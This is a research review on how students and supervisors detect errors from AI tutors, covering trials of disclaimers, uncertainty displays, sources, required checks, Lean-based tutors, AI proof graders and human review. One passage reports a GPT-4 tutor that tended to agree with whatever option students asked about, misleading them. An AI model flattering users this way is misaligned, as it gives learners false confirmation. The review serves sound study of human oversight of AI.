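Mirza and Rebello (2025), in *Help or Hype*, examined students' conversations with ChatGPT during a graded quiz. The 49 students, from a calculus-based physics course at an American community college, solved one problem alone and then a nearly identical one for which they could use ChatGPT. They were not supposed to paste in the question and ask for a solution.

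In the first problem, someone on a platform throws a firecracker horizontally at 10 m/s. The wind gives it a constant horizontal acceleration of 7 m/s², and it lands directly below the thrower. To find the height, the student first has to get the time from the horizontal motion. The firecracker is directly below its starting point when 10t = 3.5t², which gives t = 2.86 seconds, and in that time it falls 40 metres. The second problem changed only the angle of the throw.

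Students whose scores fell on the second problem had often left out part of the description, such as the acceleration, and ChatGPT's replies to them contained more errors. Its most common errors were getting the direction of the acceleration wrong and trying to find the time from the vertical motion. The direction error is easy to catch without solving the problem, because the problem states that the firecracker comes back, and it never would if the wind pushed it the way it was already going.

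Mirza and Rebello found that students who gained points had asked more about concepts, while students who lost points had asked more about procedure. One student who had solved the first problem correctly asked ChatGPT for steps on the second and lost 8 points. Another, who had struggled with the acceleration, asked what it meant and gained 10. Students may be able to compare an answer about meaning with the situation described, whereas a list of steps is easier to copy. But the students chose their own questions, and those who asked about concepts may have understood more to begin with.

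A few students used ChatGPT only to check their own work, and some of them found and corrected its mistakes. They had their own solutions to compare with its replies. The study doesn't include a count of the errors that other students missed.

Only 14 of the 39 students who used ChatGPT improved their score, so the paper's conclusion that most of them benefited is too generous. The ten who chose not to use it did worse on average, but half of them had scored at least 87% on the first problem and had little room to improve.

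Habits can also change within a single session. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, people working through game theory and Python problems copied the AI's answers more and more often. Certain participants did most of the copying, so an average error-detection rate can hide a group that has stopped judging the answers altogether.

### Why judging and learning give such different results

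The table lists how often students accepted wrong material or let it pass.

| Study | What the students were doing | Wrong material accepted or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and Oca | Judging short physics solutions | 8% |
| Selden and Selden | Judging proofs, first reading | 33%, and unsure about another 25% |
| Inglis and Alcock | Judging proofs | 52% |
| Krupp and colleagues | Solving hard problems and rating replies | 57%, leaving out neutral ratings |
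| Li and colleagues | Learning statistics with a chatbot | About 85% not reported |

Part of the difference comes from why students are reading. Students reading a proof to understand it normally assume it is valid, because a teacher or textbook supplied it, and concentrate on how it works. Inglis and Alcock treat this as a different activity from checking. Selden and Selden call the assumption reasonable, and it is, since a student who doubted every line of a textbook would learn very little. Students learning from an AI tutor make the same assumption, though the tutor is less reliable than a teacher or textbook.

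A learner can also understand an argument without asking whether it is right. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes understanding a proof's content from judging whether it proves the theorem, and treats deciding whether to trust a tool's output as part of mathematical judgement.

Students also have limited attention. A student learning what a p-value is has to follow new words, connect them with the practice problem and remember them at the same time. In their later work on chatbots, Li and colleagues attribute missed errors to overtrust, cognitive overload, and learners putting short-term gains first. Putting short-term gains first is often sensible for the student, who needs an answer to the practice problem now and may never notice any consequence of an error in the explanation.

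A learner who has the right knowledge may still fail to use it. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) gives the example of a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. A wrong answer might be that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity drains some of the ball's energy by doing negative work on the way up. Gravity does take kinetic energy from the ball on the way up, but it returns that energy on the way down, and the ball loses energy mainly when it hits the floor. A student may know this and sense that something is wrong, but accept the answer because it uses technical vocabulary. Asking the student directly whether the answer is right gives them a chance to act on that doubt.

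The survey also required a yes or no on every solution, whereas learners in the statistics course didn't have to report their doubts. The engineering students had studied the subject in a course, while many of the statistics learners were meeting it for the first time. The proof studies suggest that knowing the subject matters a great deal, because students in those studies accepted about half of the clearly flawed arguments even though they knew they were looking for faults.

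Catching most errors seems to take both a reason to look and enough knowledge to see them. Many of the future physics teachers whom Suárez and González studied had a reason to look but could not follow the AI's integrals. One student who held back explained, "not because I think it is wrong, but because there are steps it skips". Being alert made these students cautious but did not help them tell a right solution from a wrong one.

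None of these studies cleanly separates the two causes. To do that, researchers would have to give similar students material containing the same errors, and randomly assign half of them to learn from it and half to judge it. They would also have to test how much both groups remember, because students who read for faults may take in less of the explanation.

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence that a learner can do both comes from the Seldens' interviews, where students read each argument once and then came back to it. One student first called the argument for the converse a proof. After some questions from the interviewer, she was silent for 30 seconds, then said it wasn't a proof because it never showed that n was a multiple of 3. The interviewer gave no hints, but the questions kept her looking at an argument she would otherwise have left.

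## Trials of warnings, stated uncertainty and shorter answers

The student in that interview went back to the argument because someone kept asking her about it. An AI tutor usually gives only a standing notice that it can make mistakes. Designers could also make the tutor express doubt, shorten its answers, link to sources or require a check before the learner moves on. Researchers have tested all of these, but few of the experiments involved people learning a subject.

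### A disclaimer in every reply

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an early classroom trial with 199 students in an upper-year databases course at a Canadian university. The students answered a question about locking protocols, the rules that stop simultaneous users from corrupting a database. They could then revise their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. The tutor's replies to about half of the students, chosen at random, included a reminder to double-check the information.

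The question had five options, and students could select more than one. They typically asked the GPT-4 tutor whether a particular option was correct. It tended to agree, which made its replies unhelpful or wrong and often misled them. After revising, the average student scored 0.10 lower out of a possible 1 mark, but was 0.94 points more confident in the answer on a seven-point scale.

Students who saw the disclaimers lost 0.05 of a mark, and those who didn't lost 0.14. The difference has a p-value of 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Judging by how widely the scores varied, the true benefit could be anything from nothing to about 0.18 of a mark. The paper's claim that disclaimers improved performance is therefore too strong.

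Even if the benefit is real, the trial cannot show that disclaimers helped students tell good advice from bad. Students who saw them changed slightly fewer of their selections, 1.04 against 1.26 on average, though this difference wasn't significant either. Because so much of the advice was bad, any student who ignored the tutor more would have lost fewer marks, but the same reluctance could lose marks with a tutor that was usually right. On average, the students with disclaimers would have done slightly better still by keeping their original answers.

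Some students also read the tutor's full instructions before using it. Their confidence rose less than that of students who read an unrelated text, but the researchers saw no sign that this protected their scores. Afterwards, students asked for references to course material, which would make checking easier, or for guaranteed reliability. One wanted an assurance that any mistakes in an exam would count against the tutor. The researchers suspect that disclaimers lose their effect as students get used to them.

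### A warning about errors that never came

In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026), Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a warning on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were practising systems of linear equations. The tutor gave hints that the researchers had written in advance, so it never made an error. Randomly chosen students saw a pop-up message three times saying that the tutor could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw a message that only asked them to read the tutor's messages carefully.

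The warned students asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group. Their error rate was about the same (0.49 versus 0.46 per step), and the time they took did not differ significantly.

There were no errors to detect, so this is not evidence that warnings help students detect them. The warned students also turned to the tutor more often, but checking its work requires something independent of it. They may have wanted another hint to test the last one, or the warning may have made them less sure of their own work. Some may have clicked through the hints to reach an answer. Class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test, so the researchers could not compare what the two groups had learned.

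The two messages differed in whether they mentioned mistakes and in whether they told students to think critically, so either difference could have caused the extra requests. The trial still shows that a sentence or two can change how students use a tutor, even when the tutor behaves the same way.

### Shorter answers and constant doubt

In a quasi-experiment by Li and colleagues, learners reported only about 15% of a chatbot's errors. The researchers then ran a second quasi-experiment with people learning a scientific or technical subject, testing one chatbot that gave shorter answers and another that expressed uncertainty in every answer.

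Shorter answers improved detection of errors that involved logical fallacies, possibly because they keep the steps of an argument close together. Suppose a chatbot writes that right-skewed data usually have a mean above the median, and concludes that any data set with its mean above its median must be right-skewed. A careful reader can see that the conclusion doesn't follow without knowing much statistics, but has to keep both statements in mind, and in a long answer they may be several paragraphs apart.

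Shorter answers did not lead learners to use other resources more. This matters because some errors, such as a wrong definition of a p-value, read as smoothly in a short answer as in a long one, and learners can catch them only by checking a textbook or another source.

Learners adopted wrong answers less often when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but its effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make such signals more credible and keep learners who stop using the chatbot engaged with the material. A learner who discounts everything a chatbot says also loses its correct explanations, and may not replace them.

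Short answers may not always be easier to judge. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals, not learners, to judge ChatGPT's explanations of 15 critical-thinking questions. Seven of the explanations ended in a wrong conclusion. The researchers estimate that participants caught 25% of the errors in short explanations, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

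These estimates are weak evidence about length. The seven wrong explanations came in three lengths, with only two or three of each, so differences in question difficulty may explain the results. The longest explanation, at 150 words, was shorter than many worked solutions in university mathematics. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that shortening an answer always helps, since a very short one may leave out reasoning a reader needs to check the conclusion.

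### Why doubt has to vary

A tutor that hedges every answer may make learners more cautious in general, but they cannot use its hedges to decide which answers to check. The table shows this for a tutor that gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong.

| When the tutor expresses doubt | Answers with doubt | Share of these that are wrong | Share of the others that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | – | 10% |
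| Always | 100 | 10% | – |
| On a random half | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| On 7 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones | 16 | 44% | 4% |

In the first three rows, the stated doubt doesn't help a learner judge any particular answer. In the last row, checking only the 16 doubtful answers would cover seven of the ten errors.

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the speaker is right, so a calibrated tutor is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Calibration alone isn't enough to show learners which answers are wrong. A tutor that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. To help learners catch errors, its stated confidence must also tend to be lower when it is wrong.

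Language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Some methods estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much the answers agree. Such a method would assign full confidence to the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 kept repeating on the mechanics test.

Learners also have to interpret a tutor's stated confidence correctly. In research described in USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), chatbots used "likely" to mean about 80%, but people took it to mean about 65%. Percentages can also be misread. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that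 high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

The wording of stated uncertainty also matters. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), by Kim, Liao and colleagues, tested a chatbot that answered medical questions. People relied less on its wrong answers when it expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title. Impersonal statements of uncertainty were less effective. The participants were not learners.

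People can learn to interpret a confidence score that varies between answers. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 adults an AI's judgement of which colour was most common among moving dots, along with its confidence. The adults then guessed whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help. When the AI was overconfident, participants at first accepted 62% of its wrong judgements, but only 19% after 50 rounds. When high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants never adjusted.

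The participants learned under ideal conditions, because the AI was wrong half the time, its scores separated right from wrong judgements very well, and participants found out immediately whether each guess was correct. A student who accepts a wrong explanation of a theorem may not find out until an exam, if at all. A tutor could imitate these conditions with a short practice session on questions with known answers, which would let students learn how often it is right when it says it is "fairly sure".

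### Highlighting the doubtful part

A single confidence score is of limited use for a long derivation because it doesn't show which step to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays on 192 people who were not learners. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

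More detailed displays of uncertainty did not make people more careful. Those who saw uncertain words shaded agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty, perhaps because the unshaded words looked reliable. Those who saw a score for each step searched the web and opened links less, so the scores seem to have replaced independent checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reflect what current methods produce. Better scores might have had a different effect.

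The word shading measured the probability the model assigned to each word, which is different from how likely the statement is to be true. In a derivation, a model might give "therefore" and "hence" similar probabilities, then give a wrong coefficient a high one. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) reports an experiment in which 30 programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the code they would probably need to change was highlighted than when the model's least probable choices were. A mathematics tutor could similarly highlight the kinds of step that students and teachers have had to correct before.

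Highlighting can work when it points to one questionable figure. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an AI search tool reported a very small cargo space for a large car because it had used the measurement with the seats up. Shoppers seldom questioned the figure when it wasn't highlighted, but they were more likely to ask a follow-up question when a colour marked it as uncertain. A shopper can easily find the right figure by asking, but a student who sees a highlighted step in a proof still has to work out whether it is valid.

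Warren and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 5,151 people who judged answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Confidence scores and sources slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought an answer was, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. The participants were not students, and the experiment measured their impressions of the answers, which a cue can change without helping anyone find an error.

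An interactive layout may also help people spot errors. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared plain step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems with interactive versions. People judged the interactive versions more accurately for most of the nine types of error, but the difference was not significant for any single type. The participants already understood the mathematics, so the study did not test whether layout helps beginners who are still learning the method.

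### Sources

Kim and colleagues also tested explanations in the experiment where they found that links reduced reliance on wrong answers. The 308 participants were not learners, and the AI was wrong half the time. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
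| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. People agreed with right answers more often than wrong ones only when they were given sources, and the gap was just 3 to 5 percentage points. An AI tutor can't drop its explanations, because explaining is its main purpose.

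Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any of the links. When the AI was wrong, even people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to open the links, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The sources were real and relevant, which is not always true of the ones that AI tools cite.

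Sources may even discourage checking. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) found that credible sources made German adults less likely to verify AI search results, and that cues meant to encourage verification did not increase it. These adults were not learners either, but a student might similarly assume that a tutor's answer must be right if it cites the course textbook. Reading the cited page would be more useful.

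### Contradictions the learner can see

When a tutor contradicts itself, learners have a reason to doubt it even if they don't know the subject. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 70% of the time and with the consistent wrong ones 83% of the time.

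Most people still accepted the contradictory explanations, although these were short and needed no special knowledge. The contradictions also arose by chance on particular questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. Friedman and colleagues planted errors by changing only the final conclusion, so that it conflicted with the reasoning before it, and people still missed many of them. In a long derivation, a contradiction might be a plus sign that becomes a minus sign between two lines, which is much harder to see than a mismatch between two population figures.

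Contradictions between replies can also alert learners to errors. In the database trial, one student complained that the tutor "told me one thing then corrected itself" and was unsure what to believe. The student had reason to check both versions but needed another way to decide between them.

Learners can also lose trust in a chatbot because its style is inconsistent, although style is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026) gave 31 engineering graduate students a chatbot for verbal reasoning questions and varied the style of its replies, making some concise and others long, badly organised or vague. Students who noticed more inconsistency said that it had damaged their trust more (a correlation of 0.62), but noticing it had almost no relation to answering the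 questions correctly (0.07).

### Optional and required checks

A tutor can also build verification into the conversation. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) showed 477 people, who were not learners, an AI assistant that spread misinformation. One version had no way to verify the claims, another displayed a verification cue, a third required people to take a step to verify the information, and a fourth made that step optional.

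People found the misinformation less credible when they acted to verify it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) also reports that both versions involving an action, whether required or voluntary, reduced trust in the assistant. The experiment detected no difference in how much control people felt they had. The assistant gave only misinformation, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment measured only immediate reactions, so it cannot show whether people would check more carefully the next time.

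Optional checks, such as a "check this" button, may mostly attract people who already have doubts, and so do little for the students who most need them. In the German study, people who were sceptical about a result were more likely to verify it. Yazan (2026) found that the decision to verify a chatbot's answers depended mainly on how much people already trusted chatbots, and little on the answers themselves. Some people checked regardless of the context, and others trusted the chatbot by default.

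A required check is the most forceful of these cues, short of withholding the answer until the student has tried the problem. It reaches every student, but it takes time even when the answer is right, and students may learn to click through it. Requiring a check only when the tutor's confidence is low would save most of that time, but it would not prompt students to check the wrong answers that the tutor gives with full confidence.

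## Tutors designed to prevent or expose errors

Warnings and required checks leave the learner to find the tutor's errors. Designers can also change the tutor itself so that fewer errors reach the learner, or so that the remaining ones are easier to see. Six designs are common, but few studies have tested whether any of them helps learners notice errors.

| Design | Errors it can prevent | What could reveal a remaining error | Tests with learners |
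|---|---|---|---|
| Hints instead of answers | Wrong worked solutions | The learner's own working | Yes, of engagement and solution quality |
| An instructor's solution | Wrong answers, some misjudged student work | The solution, if the tutor displays it | In courses and trials, but not of error detection |
| Computer algebra | Slips in calculation | The command and its output | Apparently none |
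| A proof assistant | Invalid steps | The translation, if the tutor displays it | One small study of how students revise proofs |
| A second model as checker | Errors the two models don't share | Disagreement between the models | None, only ratings by teachers |
| A human supervisor | Errors the supervisor notices | Nothing | Yes, of message accuracy |

### Hints instead of answers

A guiding question, like those LearnLM asked, contains little that could be false and gives the student no finished solution to copy. It can still mislead if it assumes something false. A tutor that asks "How does the fact that the terms shrink to zero show that this series converges?" steers the student into an invalid argument.

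A tutor that gives hints also has to judge the student's replies, which is harder for it than answering questions. Hints may therefore replace errors in explanations with errors in judging the student's work.

Su, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots*, tested a hint-giving chatbot with 48 Hong Kong pupils aged 11 to 14. The pupils solved two problems about length and volume, such as finding the dimensions of a box for a given arrangement of ping-pong balls. They used an ordinary chatbot for one problem and the hint-giving chatbot, which asked guiding questions, for the other. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

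Pupils interacted more with the chatbot that asked questions, and in more varied ways, but their solutions were not significantly better. That chatbot also drew on their textbooks and offered translations, so its questions may not explain all of the extra interaction. The pupils could not consult any other source, and the study did not measure whether they noticed errors.

### Answers tied to an instructor's solution

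A tutor that already has a correct solution doesn't have to solve the problem. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps, using about 1,000 solutions to school word problems. They asked models whether each solution was correct and scored the answers from 0 to 1, penalising both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-3.5 scored 0.59 without a reference solution and 0.97 with one. Its score for finding the first wrong step rose only from 0.42 to 0.61.

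The correct solutions in this test were rewordings of standard ones, so the models rarely had to recognise an unusual but valid method. A word problem also has a final number to compare, whereas two valid proofs of the same theorem may have little in common. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) gave eight newer models the official solutions to competition problems and asked them to judge AI-written proofs. Having the solutions changed the models' accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and the gains were not significant.

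Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found in *When LLMs Help* that an AI grader given the instructor's solution as a reference sometimes marked students down for using a different approach.

LearnLM combined a supplied solution with hints and a supervising teacher, so its very low error rate can't be credited to any one of them.

### Computer algebra behind the tutor

A tutor built on a language model can pass its calculations to a computer algebra system. For the integral of x sin x from 0 to π, the system would return π, so the tutor would be unlikely to report 2π. But the language model still determines what to enter, so it could enter the wrong moment of inertia for a pulley.

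This design could help learners see an error if the tutor displayed the exact command it ran. A student could then check the moment of inertia in the command against a textbook, which is much easier than searching a page of algebra for a mistake. There seems to be no published test of whether learners do this.

### LeanTutor, step by step

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Few students know this language, which takes a long time to learn. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Berkeley that translates students' English proofs into Lean.

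One flawed proof in their data concerns the fact that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers. The student uses induction on b: after proving the case b = 0, the student assumes that a + d = d + a for some number d and tries to prove the same for d + 1. The student rewrites one side as (a + d) + 1 and the other as (d + a) + 1, then declares them equal. But the two sides are not yet identical, and the student never used the assumption that would make them so. LeanTutor handles such a proof in four steps:

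1. A language model translates each line of the student's proof into a Lean command. It has a correct proof from the course staff, a list of the available theorems and commands, and five sample translations.
2. Lean runs each command after the earlier ones. If Lean reports only that something remains to be proved, LeanTutor treats the line as correct and moves on. After any other error message, it marks the line as wrong and stops. Here the last line becomes a command that works only when both sides match, so Lean reports an error.
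3. LeanTutor removes the faulty line and looks for a way to finish. The language model proposes 12 possible next commands, Lean tests them, and the search continues up to eight steps deep until it completes a proof. In this case, a suitable command would use the assumption to replace a + d with d + a.
4. The language model receives the translated proof, Lean's error message and the next command. It then writes a description of the error, a hint and an explicit next step. The hint might ask which assumption the student has not used yet.

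Patel and colleagues tested the translation with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on proofs they had written themselves. It properly translated 57% of the individual steps in correct proofs, but only 18% of those proofs in full. A flawed proof counted as a success if the model translated it properly up to the error and Lean then gave an error message, which happened for 44 of 146 (30%). Without the staff's proof, all three figures were far lower. The measure is strict, since it can reject a faithful translation that is worded differently, and a current model would probably do much better.

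Two graduate students with teaching experience then rated the feedback on 21 of the 44 flawed proofs that the system had translated successfully. Each rated half of the proofs, without knowing which system had written the feedback. The table gives their average accuracy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Feedback | GPT-4o mini alone | LeanTutor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the error | 3.4 | 3.4 |
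| Hint or question | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Next step | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Lean seems to have helped with what to do next but not with explaining what had gone wrong. Twenty-one proofs are too few for much confidence in either result. The researchers also created the errors artificially, by deleting one of a proof's last steps. No students used the system, and the ratings exclude the 70% of flawed proofs for which translation failed.

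### When the translation misstates the student's claim

Lean checks the translation and never sees the student's own words. Its verdict can therefore mislead in either direction.

| | Lean accepts the step | Lean reports an error |
|---|---|---|
| The translation matches the student's claim | The step is valid | The step is wrong, or needs more detail |
| The translation misstates the claim | The student's mistake may go unnoticed | A correct step may look wrong |

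Patel and colleagues acknowledge that LeanTutor can't tell a student's error from a translation error, although they saw few such cases in spot checks. If a translation error causes correct work to be flagged, the student at least has a reason to recheck it. If the translation repairs a student's mistake, the student doesn't find out about it, and the mechanical check appears to confirm the faulty reasoning.

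Suppose a student submits the faulty proof of uniform continuity that takes the smallest of infinitely many distances. The conclusion is true and is in Lean's library, so a translator could justify the faulty step with the library theorem, and Lean would accept it. GPT-4o mini did something similar in about half of its wrong translations, copying a command from the staff's proof instead of translating what the student had written. More capable models may not solve this problem, because a model that is better at finding proofs is also better at repairing bad ones.

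The same Berkeley group has since built a tutor that shows how it interpreted the proof. In *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), a student can click on a line of the proof and read in English what Lean checked. The tutor shows verified claims in green and unverified ones in yellow, highlights ambiguous phrases along with the meaning it has assumed, and labels each statement as an assumption or a claim. These labels might have helped the students in the Seldens' study who accepted the argument that begins with n = 3m, since the tutor would have labeled as an assumption the statement that the argument should prove.

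A beginner can answer "is this what I meant?" much more easily than "is this valid?". The check can still fail, because a language model also writes the English version and may describe the Lean code wrongly. A student may also overlook a small change, such as "interval" becoming "closed interval". Guo and colleagues ran a study with 23 participants alongside a classroom deployment, which looked at how students used the feedback to revise their proofs. It is one of the few tests with actual students of an AI tutor that uses a proof assistant, but revising a proof is different from catching the tutor's mistakes.

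### AI models as graders of proofs

Most AI tutors have no proof assistant, so when a student asks whether a proof is right, a language model decides. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge proofs, using 272 problems from upper-undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight people with PhD-level training spent over 1,000 hours marking them and passed 67.7%. Seven models then marked the same proofs.

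| AI grader | Flawed proofs it passed | Sound proofs it failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | about 2% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the published pass rates. Human experts had failed about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed. GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest grader overall, but newer models have since replaced it.

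The graders tended to be most lenient in the areas of mathematics where proofs were most often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote passing proofs for every problem in differential equations, where proofs often follow a standard method, but for only 27% of those in combinatorics, where the solver often has to construct something new. As graders, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max heavily inflated scores in combinatorics. In complex analysis, some graders were harsher than the experts because they penalised standard steps that experts accept without comment. Two of the weaker graders gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

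GPT-5.2 Pro's marks matched the experts' about equally well whether it had a general marking scheme or a detailed one with instructions to penalise advanced theorems used without proof. So a student who tells a tutor to be strict may not get a stricter check.

AI graders can also be too strict with students' proofs. Mahinpei and colleagues took 30 submissions to a five-part proof question in an undergraduate course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each graded every submission. On the quality of the solution, the two assistants' grades matched 87% of the time, and the AI's grades matched the graduate assistant's 67% of the time. On the final part, which depended on the earlier ones, the assistants' grades matched 93% of the time, but the AI's matched each assistant's only 33% of the time.

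The AI often found real mistakes but penalized them more heavily. It also required students to write out steps that the course allowed them to skip. Its written feedback was better than its grades. Thirteen former teaching assistants ranked feedback without knowing who had written it. In the 81 cases where both human graders had commented, they ranked the AI's feedback first 28 times, more often than any other option. They found it too wordy when the student's work was correct.

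If both findings hold more widely, the same grader might pass a subtle error in a tutor's polished, seemingly complete proof and object to sound reasoning in a student's proof that skips steps. The two studies used different models and scales, and neither directly compared tutors' proofs with students' proofs.

### A second model as checker

Designers can have one model check a student's work and another write the reply. When Daheim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 describe the student's error before replying, teachers rated 62.5% of the replies correct, compared with 37.5% when it replied directly. The raters often disagreed, and they judged only 45% of the replies written by human teachers to be correct, so the difference between the two methods is more informative than either percentage. An AI played the students in these conversations.

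It is less clear whether the checker should be a different model. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge their own and each other's proofs for competition problems.

| Model judging | Accuracy on its own proofs | Average accuracy on the other three models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3 | 84.4% | 80.3% |

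Three of the four models did worse on their own proofs. The test set had only 292 proofs, so the individual figures are imprecise. GPT-5, which had written none of the proofs, judged 89% correctly, close to the 90% agreement between two human judges.

In a newer study, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for models to favour proofs from their own family, after allowing for the quality of the proofs and the strictness of each grader. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a grader can give its own family fair marks on average and still pass the wrong proofs. Any model used as a checker may also miss small faults. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which covers office tasks, AI judges caught 82% of attempts that failed at least four of the benchmark's checks but only 32% of those that failed one, which are more like a tutor's subtle error.

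A student who wants a second opinion on an AI tutor's answer can easily ask another company's model. Agreement between the two is weak evidence that the answer is correct, since different models often make the same mistakes.

### A human supervisor

A teacher who reads each message before the student does, as in the LearnLM trial, can stop errors that no program would catch, but only if the teacher notices them and is willing to overrule the AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it.

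Errors are also hard to notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. Rating a video takes more judgement than checking a derivation, so mathematics teachers might catch a larger share of clear-cut errors.

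### How an average hides missed errors

Supervisors and learners can ask an AI to help them check for errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what happens when that AI is wrong. The researchers collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, bias, unsafe plans and deception, and took the most common answer among three people for each question.

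Some people answered alone, while others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The table splits the questions by whether Sonnet, working alone, got them right.

| Questions | Share of all questions | People correct without help | People correct with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet was right | 65.3% | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Sonnet was wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
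| All | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The help raised accuracy by 7.3 points on about two thirds of the questions, adding 4.8 points to the overall average, and cut it by 16.1 points on the rest, subtracting 5.6. The average therefore fell by only 0.8 points, although people corrected Sonnet's errors little more than half as often as without the help. A second method, in which Google's Gemini split each task into smaller parts, showed the same pattern. Accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while overall accuracy rose by two points.

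If Sonnet had been right on 95% of the questions and people had behaved as they did here, its help would have raised overall accuracy even more, from 74% to 80%. But they would still have corrected its errors little more than half as often. An evaluation of an AI tutor that reports only average scores could miss this, so it should also report scores on the questions the tutor got wrong.

People made little use of the alternatives they were shown. On two question sets, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, those who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. The method using Gemini was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on one set it filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

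The participants were paid online workers, and none of the tasks involved tutoring. Shi and colleagues treat the comparison as observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. On two of the eight question sets, the researchers scored Sonnet with web search, but the assistant lacked it, which may have made its advice worse.

The study also found that people's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other (0.60). This suggests that a learner who forms a view before asking the AI can often provide a more independent check than a second model, but may lose that independence after seeing the AI's answer.

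Simple forms of help often fail to preserve that independence. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes earlier research in which just showing people a model's output was often ineffective. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with people who knew that a model was usually but not always right, and found no overall advantage for the simple checking methods they tested. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing advice, or giving evidence without a verdict, which led people to rely on AI more appropriately in one earlier study.

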